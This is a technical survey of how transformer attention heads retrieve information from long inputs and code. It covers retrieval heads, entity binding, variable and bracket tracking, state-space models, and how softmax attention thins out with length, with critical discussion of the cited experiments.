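The definition of a retrieval head overlaps with that of an induction head. Once a model has written "eat a" from a needle about eating a sandwich in a park, an induction head could find "sandwich" by matching the words before it, and it would count as a retrieval head. The retrieval score counts every copied token equally, so it doesn't distinguish heads that use the question to find the needle from heads that continue copying it once the model has started.

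Masking the 50 heads with the highest scores, about 5% of the total, reduced every model's result on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Masking randomly chosen heads reduced it much less. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, models reproduced part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the name of the park. With more masked, they wrote fluent but wrong sentences, such as recommending a trip to the beach. Masking also lowered scores by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles, which the models could not have answered from memory.

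Further training hardly changed which heads did the retrieval. Head scores in a base model and its fine-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.8. Wu and colleagues contrast this with correlations below 0.1 between model families, but that comparison means little because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two separately trained models could contain equivalent heads and still show almost no correlation.

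### Heads that the copying test misses

A head can help find an answer without ever attending to the exact token the model is about to write. It may attend to the whole relevant passage while the model is still processing the question. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored each head by how much it attends from the words of a question to the passages that contain the answer. They used 70 examples from a test of question answering over long conversations.

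In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the 32 highest-scoring heads on this measure were also among the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' measure. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads caused a much smaller drop. This is surprising because the researchers had selected the copying heads using that same test. One explanation is that a model has several heads that can copy a token once the passage has been located, but fewer that can locate the passage.

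### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

Both measures average over many examples and produce a fixed list of heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying criterion to each generated token separately. The needles contained random strings of letters and digits, which the model could not have memorised. In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads acted as retrieval heads at some step, but on average only about 13 did so at each step.

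Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each step with the 20 that had the highest average scores, using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one of them. The similarity averaged 0.35. Between the heads active at one step and those active at the next, it was 0.28. The overlap is larger than these figures may make it seem, because sets of different sizes can't reach a similarity of 1. If all 13 active heads belonged to the fixed 20, the similarity would be 13/20, or 0.65. A value of 0.35 means that about 8 or 9 of the 13 did.

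Extending the fixed list to 100 heads reduces the similarity to 0.12, close to the highest possible value of 0.13 (13/100). By this arithmetic, the list includes more than 12 of the 13 heads active at a typical step, although Lin and colleagues take the result as a sign that even a longer list misses most of the active heads. The active heads change from token to token, but nearly all of them come from about a tenth of the model's heads.

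Lin and colleagues tested whether the heads active at a particular step matter. They had the model generate a token, identified the heads that had just copied it, masked them, and had the model generate the token again. Accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0 as the number of masked heads rose to 20 per step. Other heads began to copy instead, including an average of between 4.5 and 7 of the fixed top 20, but they could not make up for the lost accuracy. Masking a similar number of heads from the fixed list reduced accuracy less.

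This comparison favours the step-specific heads because the procedure picks them using the token being copied. At each step, the procedure removes heads known to be attending to the right answer, while the fixed list inevitably includes some inactive heads. The result shows that copying at each step depends on a small group of heads, but not that this group has an ability the fixed heads lack.

Another experiment by Lin and colleagues avoids most of this problem. They trained a small network to predict the relevant heads from the model's internal state, then let the model answer questions using only the passages that the five predicted heads attended to. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% of the questions correctly this way, compared with 39.8% with five fixed heads. With ten heads, the scores were almost equal, at 28.6% with predicted heads and 28.0% with fixed ones. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B did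 better with fixed heads, by 42.8% to 38.4%, and in three other models the two methods were within two percentage points. The practical advantage of tracking heads step by step is therefore small and inconsistent so far.

### Strengthening retrieval through training

If retrieval heads are important for using long texts, training a model to rely on them more should improve its performance. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, generated answers with a normal model and with a copy whose retrieval heads were masked, then trained the normal model to prefer its own answers over the copy's. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's score on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68. Masking other heads instead raised the score to only 47.19 after the same training, so about two-thirds of the gain was specific to retrieval heads.

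The result was weaker for Qwen3-8B. Its score rose from 44.73 to 45.62, but masking heads at random gave 45.86. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to retrieval being spread across more heads in Qwen3 than in Llama-3.1.

The width of the heads also matters. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compared models that divided the same number of attention parameters among either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. On the RULER tests, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 35.93 with heads of width 128 and 50.93 with heads of width 512, in a single run of each. Models with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 31.25 and 41.21 over three runs, though scores varied considerably between runs.

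The smaller models had about the same number of retrieval heads at both widths, seven and six. Because the models with wide heads had a quarter as many heads in total, about 26% of their heads were retrieval heads, compared with 7% in the models with narrow heads. The figure of 3–6% from Wu and colleagues therefore depends partly on how models divide their attention into heads.

Tokui and colleagues also widened only part of each head. Widening the queries and keys raised the average score to 37.78, while widening the values left it at 31.28. Scores varied so much between runs that this is only suggestive, but the main difficulty seems to be finding the right place, more than carrying the information back.

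Most of these heads already existed before the models trained on long texts. In the wide-head models, this training also improved retrieval when Tokui and colleagues froze all the attention matrices. This agrees with the earlier experiments on random query and key matrices, where changes elsewhere in the network were enough to change where heads attend.

### Keeping facts about different people apart

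Suppose a model is given the text "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Both names appear in the same kind of sentence, so to answer correctly the model needs some record that Ann and pie belong together, which researchers call binding. Matching "pie" with its earlier occurrence and copying the next word would not help, because the answer comes before "pie".

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families records which things in a text belong together. In their account, a model adds matching vectors, called binding IDs, to the activations of things that belong together. For "a green square and a blue circle", it would mark "green" and "square" with one ID and "blue" and "circle" with another. It can then find the circle's colour by looking for the colour with the same ID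 as "circle". Their interventions on the activations support this account. They also found that the IDs vary continuously and that nearby IDs are harder for a model to tell apart.

Later work suggested that models find the answer mainly by its position in the list, such as "second pair". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) argues that this works well only for short lists, and that models also use two other methods. In lexical lookup, the model searches for the group that contains the name in the question. In reflexive lookup, it follows a pointer directly to the answer.

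They separated the three methods by activation patching. The original prompt lists the pairs Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie and Tim–tea and asks what Tim loves. The other prompt lists Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam and Tim–tea and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from the second prompt into the first, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. Each method then predicts a different answer:

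| Method | What the copied vector specifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the position of "pie" | pie |
| No effect of the patch | – | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this kind of test on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, with lists of 20 groups, position almost fully determined the answer when it indicated a group at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the indicated position, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly there. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that similar IDs are easy to confuse.

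In the middle of the list, the model relied more on the other two methods, and word order determined which one it used. In "Tim loves tea", the causal mask allows information about Tim to reach "tea", but not the reverse. If the question is what Tim loves, the model can search for a position marked with "Tim" and find "tea". If the question is who loves tea, the model can't find "Tim" this way, because the position of "Tim" contains no information about tea. It can instead look up "tea", get a pointer to "Tim" there, and follow it in a later layer.

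The prediction for the reflexive method would also hold if the copied vector contained the answer "pie" itself instead of a pointer to it. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the vector from a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original text. If the vector contained the answer, the model should now say "cod". It didn't, but it did when they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval. Before retrieval, then, the vector seems to contain a pointer that can't retrieve an answer missing from the text.

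They also combined the methods in a simple formula that predicts how the patched model divides its probability among the groups. The table shows how closely several versions of the formula matched Gemma 2 2B on a list of 20 groups, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. Each group contained three items, and the columns show which item the question asked for.

| Version of the formula | First item | Middle item | Last item |
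|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical lookup | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive lookup | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Approximate position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that the full formula averages 0.95, against 0.44 for exact position. Much of that difference arises because the second formula assumes the model locates the position without error, which makes it worse than treating all groups as equally likely. A position-only formula that allows for approximate positions reaches 0.69 to 0.84. The full formula still fits clearly better, and removing lexical or reflexive lookup hurts most where we would expect it to from word order.

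The same three methods appeared when the researchers put unrelated sentences between the groups. As the filler grew to about 10,000 tokens, lexical lookup weakened and the model relied more on position, even though its positional information also became less precise. Almost no positional information remained for groups in the first half of the text, except the first group.

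## How does attention follow variables and nesting in code?

In a program, the link between a variable's use and its definition is usually exact, whereas readers can disagree about which noun a pronoun refers to. Software can find the definition no matter how many tokens separate it from the use. Researchers can therefore check a head's attention weights at each use against the known definition, in as many files as they like.

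Most studies take these answers from two structures, the syntax tree and the data-flow graph. A parser builds the syntax tree, which records how the parts of a program nest. In `print(str(1))`, for example, the call to `str` is inside the call to `print`. The data-flow graph connects two occurrences of variables if a value passes from one to the other. A use of a variable can have more than one definition, for instance if both branches of an `if` statement assign it.

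In code, finding a variable's name is also a different task from finding its value. To complete `return a +`, a model needs the name of a suitable variable, but to state what a program prints, it needs a variable's value, which may be several assignments away.

### Tracing a chain of assignments

Suppose a model has to state what this program prints: `a = 42; b = a; c = b; print(c)`. Under the causal mask, the token to the right of an equals sign can attend to the name on its left, but the name can't attend to the token on its right. The value therefore has to travel through the right-hand sides:

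| Step | Position that attends | Position it attends to | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | each right-hand side | the name to its left | "assigned to a", "assigned to b" or "assigned to c" |
| 2 | `a` in `b = a` | `42` | 42 |
| 3 | `b` in `c = b` | `a` in `b = a` | 42 |
| 4 | `c` in `print(c)` | `b` in `c = b` | 42 |
| 5 | the last position | `c` in `print(c)` | 42 |

The first two steps work like the induction head in the Aunt Sally example, with "assigned to a" in place of "preceded by Aunt". Each step uses the previous step's result, so it has to happen in a later layer, and a longer chain of assignments needs more layers.

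The value can reach `print(c)` one layer earlier if the model follows two assignments at once. While `a` in `b = a` copies 42, `c` in `print(c)` can attend to `b` in `c = b` and copy the name b. In the next layer, `c` in `print(c)` attends to the position marked "assigned to b", which by then holds 42, and copies the value. On longer chains, each additional layer can double the number of assignments this method covers.

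Both routes need sharp matches, because a head averages whatever it attends to. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) interprets attention as soft variable binding, in which keys stand for roles, such as variables, and values stand for their contents. In this account, a model confuses variables when their keys are too similar. If the program also contained `d = 7`, the marks for `a` and `d` might score 3 and 2 at a use of `a`. The head would then output 73% of the vector for 42 plus 27% of the vector for 7.

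### A model trained on assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs much like this one. Each program has 16 assignments, with single-letter variables and single-digit values, followed by a line naming the variable whose value the model must give. A chain of one to four assignments, or hops, links that variable to its value (three in the running example). The programs also contain distractor chains, some of which branch off the correct one. When the researchers tried simpler programs, models solved them with shortcuts, such as choosing the value at the start of the longest chain.

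The model learned in three stages. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy stayed at about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model began to answer with the number on line 1, or sometimes the one on line 2. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Accuracy began to rise again after step 14,000 and eventually passed 99.9%. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same stages. Leaving 10% of the combinations of variable and number out of the training data made little difference, so the model had not simply memorised the combinations it had seen.

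The researchers traced the value through the trained model with activation patching, replacing some of the model's activations with those from a run on a copy of the program that had a different number at the start of the chain.

When the answer was not on the first two lines, the value mostly moved along the right-hand sides, as in the table above. Head 5 of layer 6 contributed most to the first hop, and head 7 of layer 7 contributed less. Head 2 of layer 7, head 3 of layer 8 and head 4 of layer 9 contributed most to the second and third hops, and three heads in layer 11 brought the value to the last position. Head 3 of layer 8 took part in both the second and third hops, so the model does not use entirely separate heads for each hop.

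The model also represents variable names and numbers largely separately. Wu, Geiger and Millière found 10 directions in the residual stream that indicate the number and 26 that indicate the variable's name. Swapping only these directions between two programs had the intended effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. A head needs this separation to match on the name and copy the number.

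An ordinary interpreter keeps a table of every variable's current value. The researchers used linear classifiers to look for such a table in the vectors at the ends of lines, but even the best classifier recovered the complete table only 9% of the time. This fits the patching results, in which the values are spread over the right-hand sides and the model combines only those it needs.

### A shortcut that survives training

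The model still uses the shortcut from the second stage after learning to follow the chain. When the number is on line 1 and the chain has at least two hops, patching shows that the number bypasses the chain and reaches the last position at layer 1. The slower chain-following mechanism overrides the shortcut when it would give the wrong answer.

The shortcut isn't apparent from the model's 99.9% test accuracy, but it shows up on programs of other lengths. Wu, Geiger and Millière tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the number was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The running example is short and has its number on line 1, so it is the kind of program this model tends to get wrong.

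The model also followed chains of up to 13 hops, although it had trained on at most four, as long as the number wasn't near the top of the program. The researchers take this as evidence of a systematic method. But a model with 12 layers can't follow 13 hops at one hop per layer, and the heads they identified for the hops are in only four layers. The model may use something like the faster route described above. In programs with four hops, patching could no longer locate the number after the second right-hand side. This would fit a route that skips positions, but the number might also have been spread over several positions at once.

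The longest tests may also have been easier than they look. If they kept the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain leaves only three other lines, so the program contains at most four numbers to choose from. High accuracy on them is still better than guessing, but it is weaker evidence than the same accuracy with many distractors.

### Definition-use links in general language models

A model that sees nothing but assignments has every reason to develop heads for them. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, looked for similar heads in two general models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For each head, they computed the binding strength, which is the attention that goes from a variable's use to its definition, averaged over many uses:

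binding strength = average over uses u of Σ A(u, v), with the sum running over the definitions v of u

If a head gives the right definitions weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 at three uses, its binding strength is 0.6. In both models, a few heads had much higher binding strengths than the rest, for both Python and JavaScript.

To test whether these heads matter, Zhao and Du hid one use of a variable in a program, such as the `b` in `return a + b`, and had the models fill in the name. They then switched off the eight heads with the highest binding strength, or eight random heads.

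| Model and language | Intact model | Without top 8 heads | Without 8 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 33.5% | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 30.4% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 89.0% | 85.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 86.1% | 82.1% | 86.2% |

Switching off the binding heads lowered performance more than switching off random heads in all four comparisons, by about 3 to 4 percentage points. This supports the view that the binding heads contribute. However, Zhao and Du report no repeated runs or error bars, and for Llama on Python, switching off random heads lowered performance by 4 points, compared with 7 for the binding heads.

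### What the remaining accuracy implies

Without its eight strongest binding heads, Qwen keeps about 96% of its accuracy on Python, possibly because other heads compensate. Eight heads are less than 1% of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, and earlier experiments on names and word pairs showed that other heads can take over when some stop attending to the right place.

A model may also be able to do the task without linking the variable to its definition. It can often guess a missing variable from its most recent use, the names of nearby functions, or conventions such as using `i` in a loop. Zhao and Du don't break down the results by the distance between definition and use, though doing so would help to distinguish such guesses from predictions that rely on the definition.

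How they chose the heads may matter too. Binding strength measures attention from a use that the model can already read, but the test hides that use. Different heads could therefore choose the missing name. The measure may also overlook heads that follow values. In the running example, the value passes from `42` to the `a` in `b = a`. If the only definition token is the `a` on the left of the first equals sign, a head that attends directly to `42` has a binding strength of zero.

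These results provide less evidence about whether a small set of heads can perform the task on their own. For prose, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports that a small set of heads reached an accuracy of 0.89 with the rest ablated, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of the same size.

Zhao and Du also tried to strengthen the binding heads by fine-tuning each model with an extra loss term that favors attention from these eight heads to the definition over other tokens. On Python, Llama's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 36.2%, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. But sharpening attention without specifying where it should go raised accuracy to 35.1%. Across the two models and two languages, this simpler method achieved 59–83% of the full method's gain. The full method also gives variables five times the weight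 of other tokens in the usual prediction loss, so the rest of the gain may not come entirely from the definition-use links.

It is also unclear how well a binding head can tell variables apart. Zhao and Du found a binding head in Qwen whose matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ has an effective rank of 1.19, so a single direction dominates it. They see this as a sign of a precise pointer from use to definition. But if the rank were exactly 1, the matrix would reduce each query and each key to one number and multiply the two. All uses with a positive number would then rank the definitions in the same order, so the head could not send `a` to one definition and `b` to another. The dominant direction alone can therefore mark a token as a definition but can't match names. Weaker directions and position encodings may help the head distinguish variables.

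### Why these links form late in training

Zhao and Du offer an explanation for the late appearance of such heads. Training changes an attention score s in proportion to the effect of a small change in s on the loss L. For softmax, this effect is

dL/ds = A × (g − ḡ)

Here A is the attention weight for s, g is the effect on the loss of increasing that weight, and ḡ is the attention-weighted average of g over all positions. If the bracket stays about the same, the training signal is proportional to A, so a link that gets almost no attention changes slowly, even if it would be very useful.

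For example, suppose a head at `c` in `print(c)` divides its attention between the definition of `c` and an equals sign. More weight on the definition would lower the loss at a rate of 1, so its g is −1. Weight on the equals sign has no effect, so its g is 0. The signal on the definition's score is then −A(1 − A), where A is the weight on the definition. If the two scores are equal, A is 0.5 and the signal has a size of 0.25. If the equals sign scores 6 points higher, A and the size of the signal are both about 0.0025, so the signal is about 100 times weaker.

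Zhao and Du argue that frequent local patterns, such as punctuation, draw attention early in training and delay learning of the links between variables. In small transformers trained on artificial code, attention shifted from punctuation to the relevant variables at about the time the models learned each task. When the researchers blocked the gradients on the embeddings of syntax tokens, or removed those tokens from the data, the models learned the links sooner. Adding noise to the gradients on variables delayed learning.

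The formula is sound, but these experiments don't show that it is the main cause. Noise in the gradients on variables would slow learning under almost any theory. Removing punctuation shortens the programs, so a head that attends evenly gives each definition more weight from the start. The reported runs also use a single random seed.

In the experiment by Wu, Geiger and Millière, the chain-following mechanism also formed last, but its main competitor was a shortcut to the number on line 1. The formula applies whichever wrong position a head attends to. The shortcut may also have delayed learning in a simpler way, because a model that already answers 56% of the programs correctly has fewer errors to learn from.

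Zhao and Du also used the running example to compare three training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. They asked for the value of b and counted `a` as the correct answer, so the model had to follow only one hop and didn't need to find 42. They chose the head that attended most to the right token at the end of training and looked at its attention patterns earlier in training. The link formed later and less clearly for code than for equivalent English sentences such as "The Alpha is the Bravo". They attribute this partly to the stronger pull of syntax in code and partly to the smaller amount of code in Pythia's training data, but the comparison can't separate these causes.

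### Nested brackets

Nesting is a different problem from following variables, because whether two brackets match depends on everything between them. In `( [ ( ) ]`, the closing square bracket matches the second symbol, even though a round opening bracket is closer.

Two layers of attention can keep track of nested brackets. Suppose each opening bracket has a value of 1 and each closing bracket has a value of −1. After `( [ ( )`, a head that attends evenly to all four symbols computes a mean of 0.5. Multiplying this by the number of symbols gives a depth of 2, so two brackets are still open. In the next layer, a head can attend to the most recent opening bracket at depth 2, which is `[`, so a closing bracket at this point must be `]`. As the sequence gets longer, the means for different depths move closer together, and the model needs more numerical precision to distinguish them.

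*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proves that attention can handle nested brackets of several types if the depth has a fixed limit D. Two layers of ordinary attention are enough to generate such sequences. The paper's construction for recognising them uses D + 1 layers of hard attention, in which a head attends only to the position with the highest score. Earlier proofs showed limits on how attention handles nesting of unlimited depth, but programs rarely nest very deeply. In the paper's experiments, trained models also handled sequences longer than those in training almost perfectly.

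Training does not always find a good solution. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) found that attention models for two types of bracket failed completely on long sequences unless each sequence began with a special start symbol. With this symbol, accuracy was 58.82%, about as good as an LSTM's. The symbol may help because a head that attends evenly to n symbols gives it a weight of 1/n, which the model can use to work out the sequence length and turn a mean into a count. The better model's attention maps resembled a stack, the structure a parser uses to match brackets, but models can also match brackets correctly with misleading attention patterns.

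### Brackets in trained code models

Many tokenisers treat `))` or `)))` as a single token, so a language model writing code often has to decide how many brackets to close all at once. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, tested CodeLlama-7B on 168 unfinished lines such as `print(str(str(12`. The model was always right when two or four closing brackets were missing, but only 76.2% of the time when three were.

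The odd result for lines that needed three closing brackets comes from the test items. All the errors occurred in lines with 9 to 11 opening brackets, some already closed, while the lines that needed four closing brackets had at most eight opening brackets. The main difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of many brackets, which fits the idea that larger counts are harder to distinguish.

The QK circuits of two attention heads in the model direct attention mainly to the innermost function call that is still open, but the heads' outputs differ. Head 0 of layer 30 raises the probability of the correct number of closing brackets. Head 24 of layer 27 always raises the probability of exactly two, which improves the prediction when two are missing and makes it worse otherwise.

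*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. All closed one or two brackets correctly, but most had low accuracy with three or four. The GPT-2 models failed every case with four. In CodeLlama-7B, head 0 of layer 30 was nearly perfect on every version of the task, while the full model averaged 96%. The comparison favours the head, which only had to rank the right token above three alternatives.

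Most other components were reliable on at most one version of the task, and many promoted both right and wrong tokens. Rai and colleagues suspected that these components outweighed the reliable ones, so they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads and feed-forward units by a factor between 1.1 and 2. This raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. The result is good evidence that these models were already computing the right answer, but that it had too little influence on the output.

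### Scope

To find a variable's definition, a model sometimes has to track nesting as well as match names. In Python, the main program can set `x = 1` and then define a function that sets its own local `x = 2`. If the main program then prints `x`, it prints 1, even though `x = 2` is the closer assignment in the text. A head that always attends to the closest earlier assignment of a name would attend to the wrong one.

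The experiments on variables provide little evidence about this ability. Wu, Geiger and Millière use programs with no functions or blocks. In their fine-tuning data, Zhao and Du label the first occurrence of each name as its definition and all later ones as uses. This rule mislabels names whenever a program reassigns a variable or reuses its name in another function.

### Comparing attention with syntax trees

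Another approach compares a model's whole attention pattern with the syntax tree. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 analysis by Wan and colleagues among studies of code structure in attention maps and internal representations.

*Structure-aware Fine-tuning for Code Pre-trained Models* (2024) uses the comparison to train models. It measures the shortest path through the tree between each pair of tokens, calculates how much these distances differ from the attention pattern, and adds the difference to the training loss. It builds on a 2022 claim that models perform better when their attention matches the structure of code more closely.

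A close match between attention and the tree is hard to interpret without a baseline, because tokens that are close in the tree are often close in the text too. A head that attends only to neighbouring tokens would match the tree fairly well. Definition-use links are a stricter test, since such a head would miss the distant ones.

A clearer attention pattern may improve output only slightly. *CSA-Trans* (2024) describes a transformer that receives the nodes of the syntax tree as input. With ordinary attention, most nodes attended to the same few others, but with a learned mask controlling which nodes can attend to each other, the weights varied much more and often linked a variable to related ones. BLEU scores rose only from 45.64 to 46.02 for Java and from 35.38 to 35.81 for Python.

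### State-space models on code

If attention is particularly good at following distant variables, a transformer should represent these links better than a state-space model. Wu, Verma and colleagues compared RoCoder, a transformer, with CodeSSM, a state-space model of similar size trained on the same amount of data. Unlike Mamba, CodeSSM combines tokens with the same filters for every input. RoCoder and CodeSSM both process code in both directions and were trained on sequences of at most 256 tokens.

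The researchers took the models' vectors for pairs of tokens and tested whether they could recover three relations from them:

- whether the two tokens have the same parent in the syntax tree
- how far apart they are in the tree, from 2 to 6 steps
- whether a data-flow edge connects them, and of which type

The method groups pairs with the same label into clusters whose convex hulls don't overlap, then gives each new pair the label of the nearest cluster. It doesn't train a classifier, so a high score is less likely to come from the probe itself.

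After pretraining, CodeSSM represented the syntax tree better than RoCoder. On data flow, the two were similar in early layers, but CodeSSM was clearly better in later ones, where RoCoder's accuracy declined. The gap was larger for programs of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. CodeSSM's data-flow accuracy was highest on programs of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, but RoCoder needed too much memory for the researchers to run it at that length.

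In two example programs, the connected variables are 1,099 and 1,486 tokens apart. One of these programs stores `start_time` at the beginning of a function and doesn't use it again until the last message, which reports how long the function took. The results don't include separate scores for pairs more than 1,000 tokens apart, so they don't show how well either model does at that distance.

Programs of this length are also at least four times as long as any the models saw in training. RoCoder may therefore have done poorly because its position encodings work less well at unfamiliar lengths, and a transformer trained on longer programs might do better. The probe is also given both variables and only has to recognise how they are related, which is easier than finding the right definition among many candidates. If connected occurrences often have the same name, matching names may account for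 part of the score. The results are therefore compatible with the earlier experiments in which transformers were much better than recurrent models at retrieving one item from a long list.

Both models then trained on inferring the types of variables, which requires nearby as well as distant context. The transformer, RoCoder, became better at representing syntax over short distances, while CodeSSM lost some of what it had learned. Wu, Verma and colleagues found that the filters in CodeSSM's early layers had shifted towards short distances during this training, and they argue that one filter in each direction per layer isn't enough to cover both short and long distances.

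Adding a separate path for neighbouring tokens raised CodeSSM's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on type inference from 59.24 to 60.04, and using eight filters in each direction raised it to 61.22. On a code search task, the same changes raised the score from 25.31 to 30.26 and 31.30, respectively. The larger gains on search suggest that the original design was too limited in general, and that its problem with short distances only partly explains its weakness on type inference.

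## What goes wrong with attention in very long inputs?

An attention head can retrieve a word or a variable only if it puts enough weight on the right position. This gets harder in longer inputs because every additional token adds to the denominator of the softmax. Models also use some parts of a long input less reliably than others, and they can lose details when they combine thousands of tokens into one vector.

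### How attention thins out

Suppose one position is relevant and its score exceeds the scores of the other n − 1 positions by a margin m. If the others all score 0, softmax gives the relevant position a weight of

e^m / (e^m + n − 1)

With a margin of 10, e^m is about 22,000, which outweighs 1,000 competitors but not a million. Solving for m gives the margin that a head needs to reach a weight of p:

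m = ln(n − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))

| Tokens | Weight with a margin of 10 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.0 |

The margin must therefore grow like ln n, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. This growth is slow, but training on short texts puts no pressure on a head to develop the larger margins that long texts require.

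Near matches interfere with attention more than unrelated text does. A token whose score before softmax is only 1 below the relevant token's gets as much weight as about 8,100 tokens whose scores are 10 below.

### Why softmax cannot stay sharp at every length

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that thinning eventually affects every head that attends to the whole input. If the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores is δ, no weight can exceed e^δ / n. The scores, and therefore δ, stay within limits that don't depend on n, because a finite vocabulary has finitely many embeddings, averages stay in the convex hull of the vectors that go into them, and continuous layers keep bounded vectors bounded.

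The theorem assumes a trained model with fixed parameters and a fixed temperature above zero (the temperature is a number that divides all the scores before the softmax). It doesn't cover heads that attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens or that pick the position with the highest score.

It also does not establish how long a text must be before thinning matters. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Gemma 2B averaged 5.7 across heads. At the end of such a file, a head with this gap can give a single token at most 7% of its weight. But the widest gap was 14.8, and a head with that gap could give one token among a million 72% of its weight if all the others had the lowest score.

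Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and name which of ten classes it belonged to. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 70.1% with 512 and 12.4% with 16,384, which is close to guessing. The drop probably has another cause besides thinning. The items' sizes were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the largest item is closer to the runner-up in a larger set.

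### What several heads and layers can do

Later layers can sometimes still use information that received a small weight. Suppose the relevant value is 1 and the values at the other positions are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a million tokens and a margin of 10, the relevant position contributes 0.02 to the output. The other values largely cancel out, and their average is typically about 0.001 from zero. A later layer can amplify the relevant contribution, and if several heads write the same information, their contributions add up. This works less well if the other values don't cancel, or if the stream already contains much larger vectors.

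Earlier layers can also widen the margin by marking promising positions, so that a later head matches on several properties. As with rank collapse, residual connections limit the damage, and Veličković and colleagues note that later matrices can widen the gaps between scores again. But the limits on the scores in their proof apply to every layer, so adding layers postpones thinning without preventing it. Attention sinks and gates can reduce a head's output when nothing matches, but they don't strengthen a weak match.

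### Information in the middle

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that language models were worse at answering questions about several documents when the relevant information was in the middle of the input than when it was near the beginning or end. This effect, known as "lost in the middle", is weaker in recent models on simple retrieval tests.

In some harder tests, models still do worse when the relevant text is in the middle of a long input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long input and filled the rest with other text. When the filler consisted of solved maths problems and the input had 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems at the end and 8% in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% at the end and 68% in the middle. Three other recent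 models each did about as well in the middle as at the end.

With unanswered maths problems as filler, all four recent models did worse in the middle, even in inputs of only 8,000 tokens:

| Model | At the end | In the middle | Twice in the middle | In the middle and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
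| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |

Each figure comes from 50 problems. The last column shows that the models can solve the problems even with filler in the input. But they may have answered the wrong question, since the input contained many similar ones and the last would be a natural choice. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end. The results therefore show that position matters, but not that the models failed to read the middle.

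### Many tokens in one last vector

To affect a language model's prediction of the next token, information must reach the final vector at the last position. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) count the paths it can take. At each layer, information can stay at its position or move to a later one. With five tokens and three layers, there are 15 paths from the first token to the last position, 6 from the third token, and only 1 from the last token.

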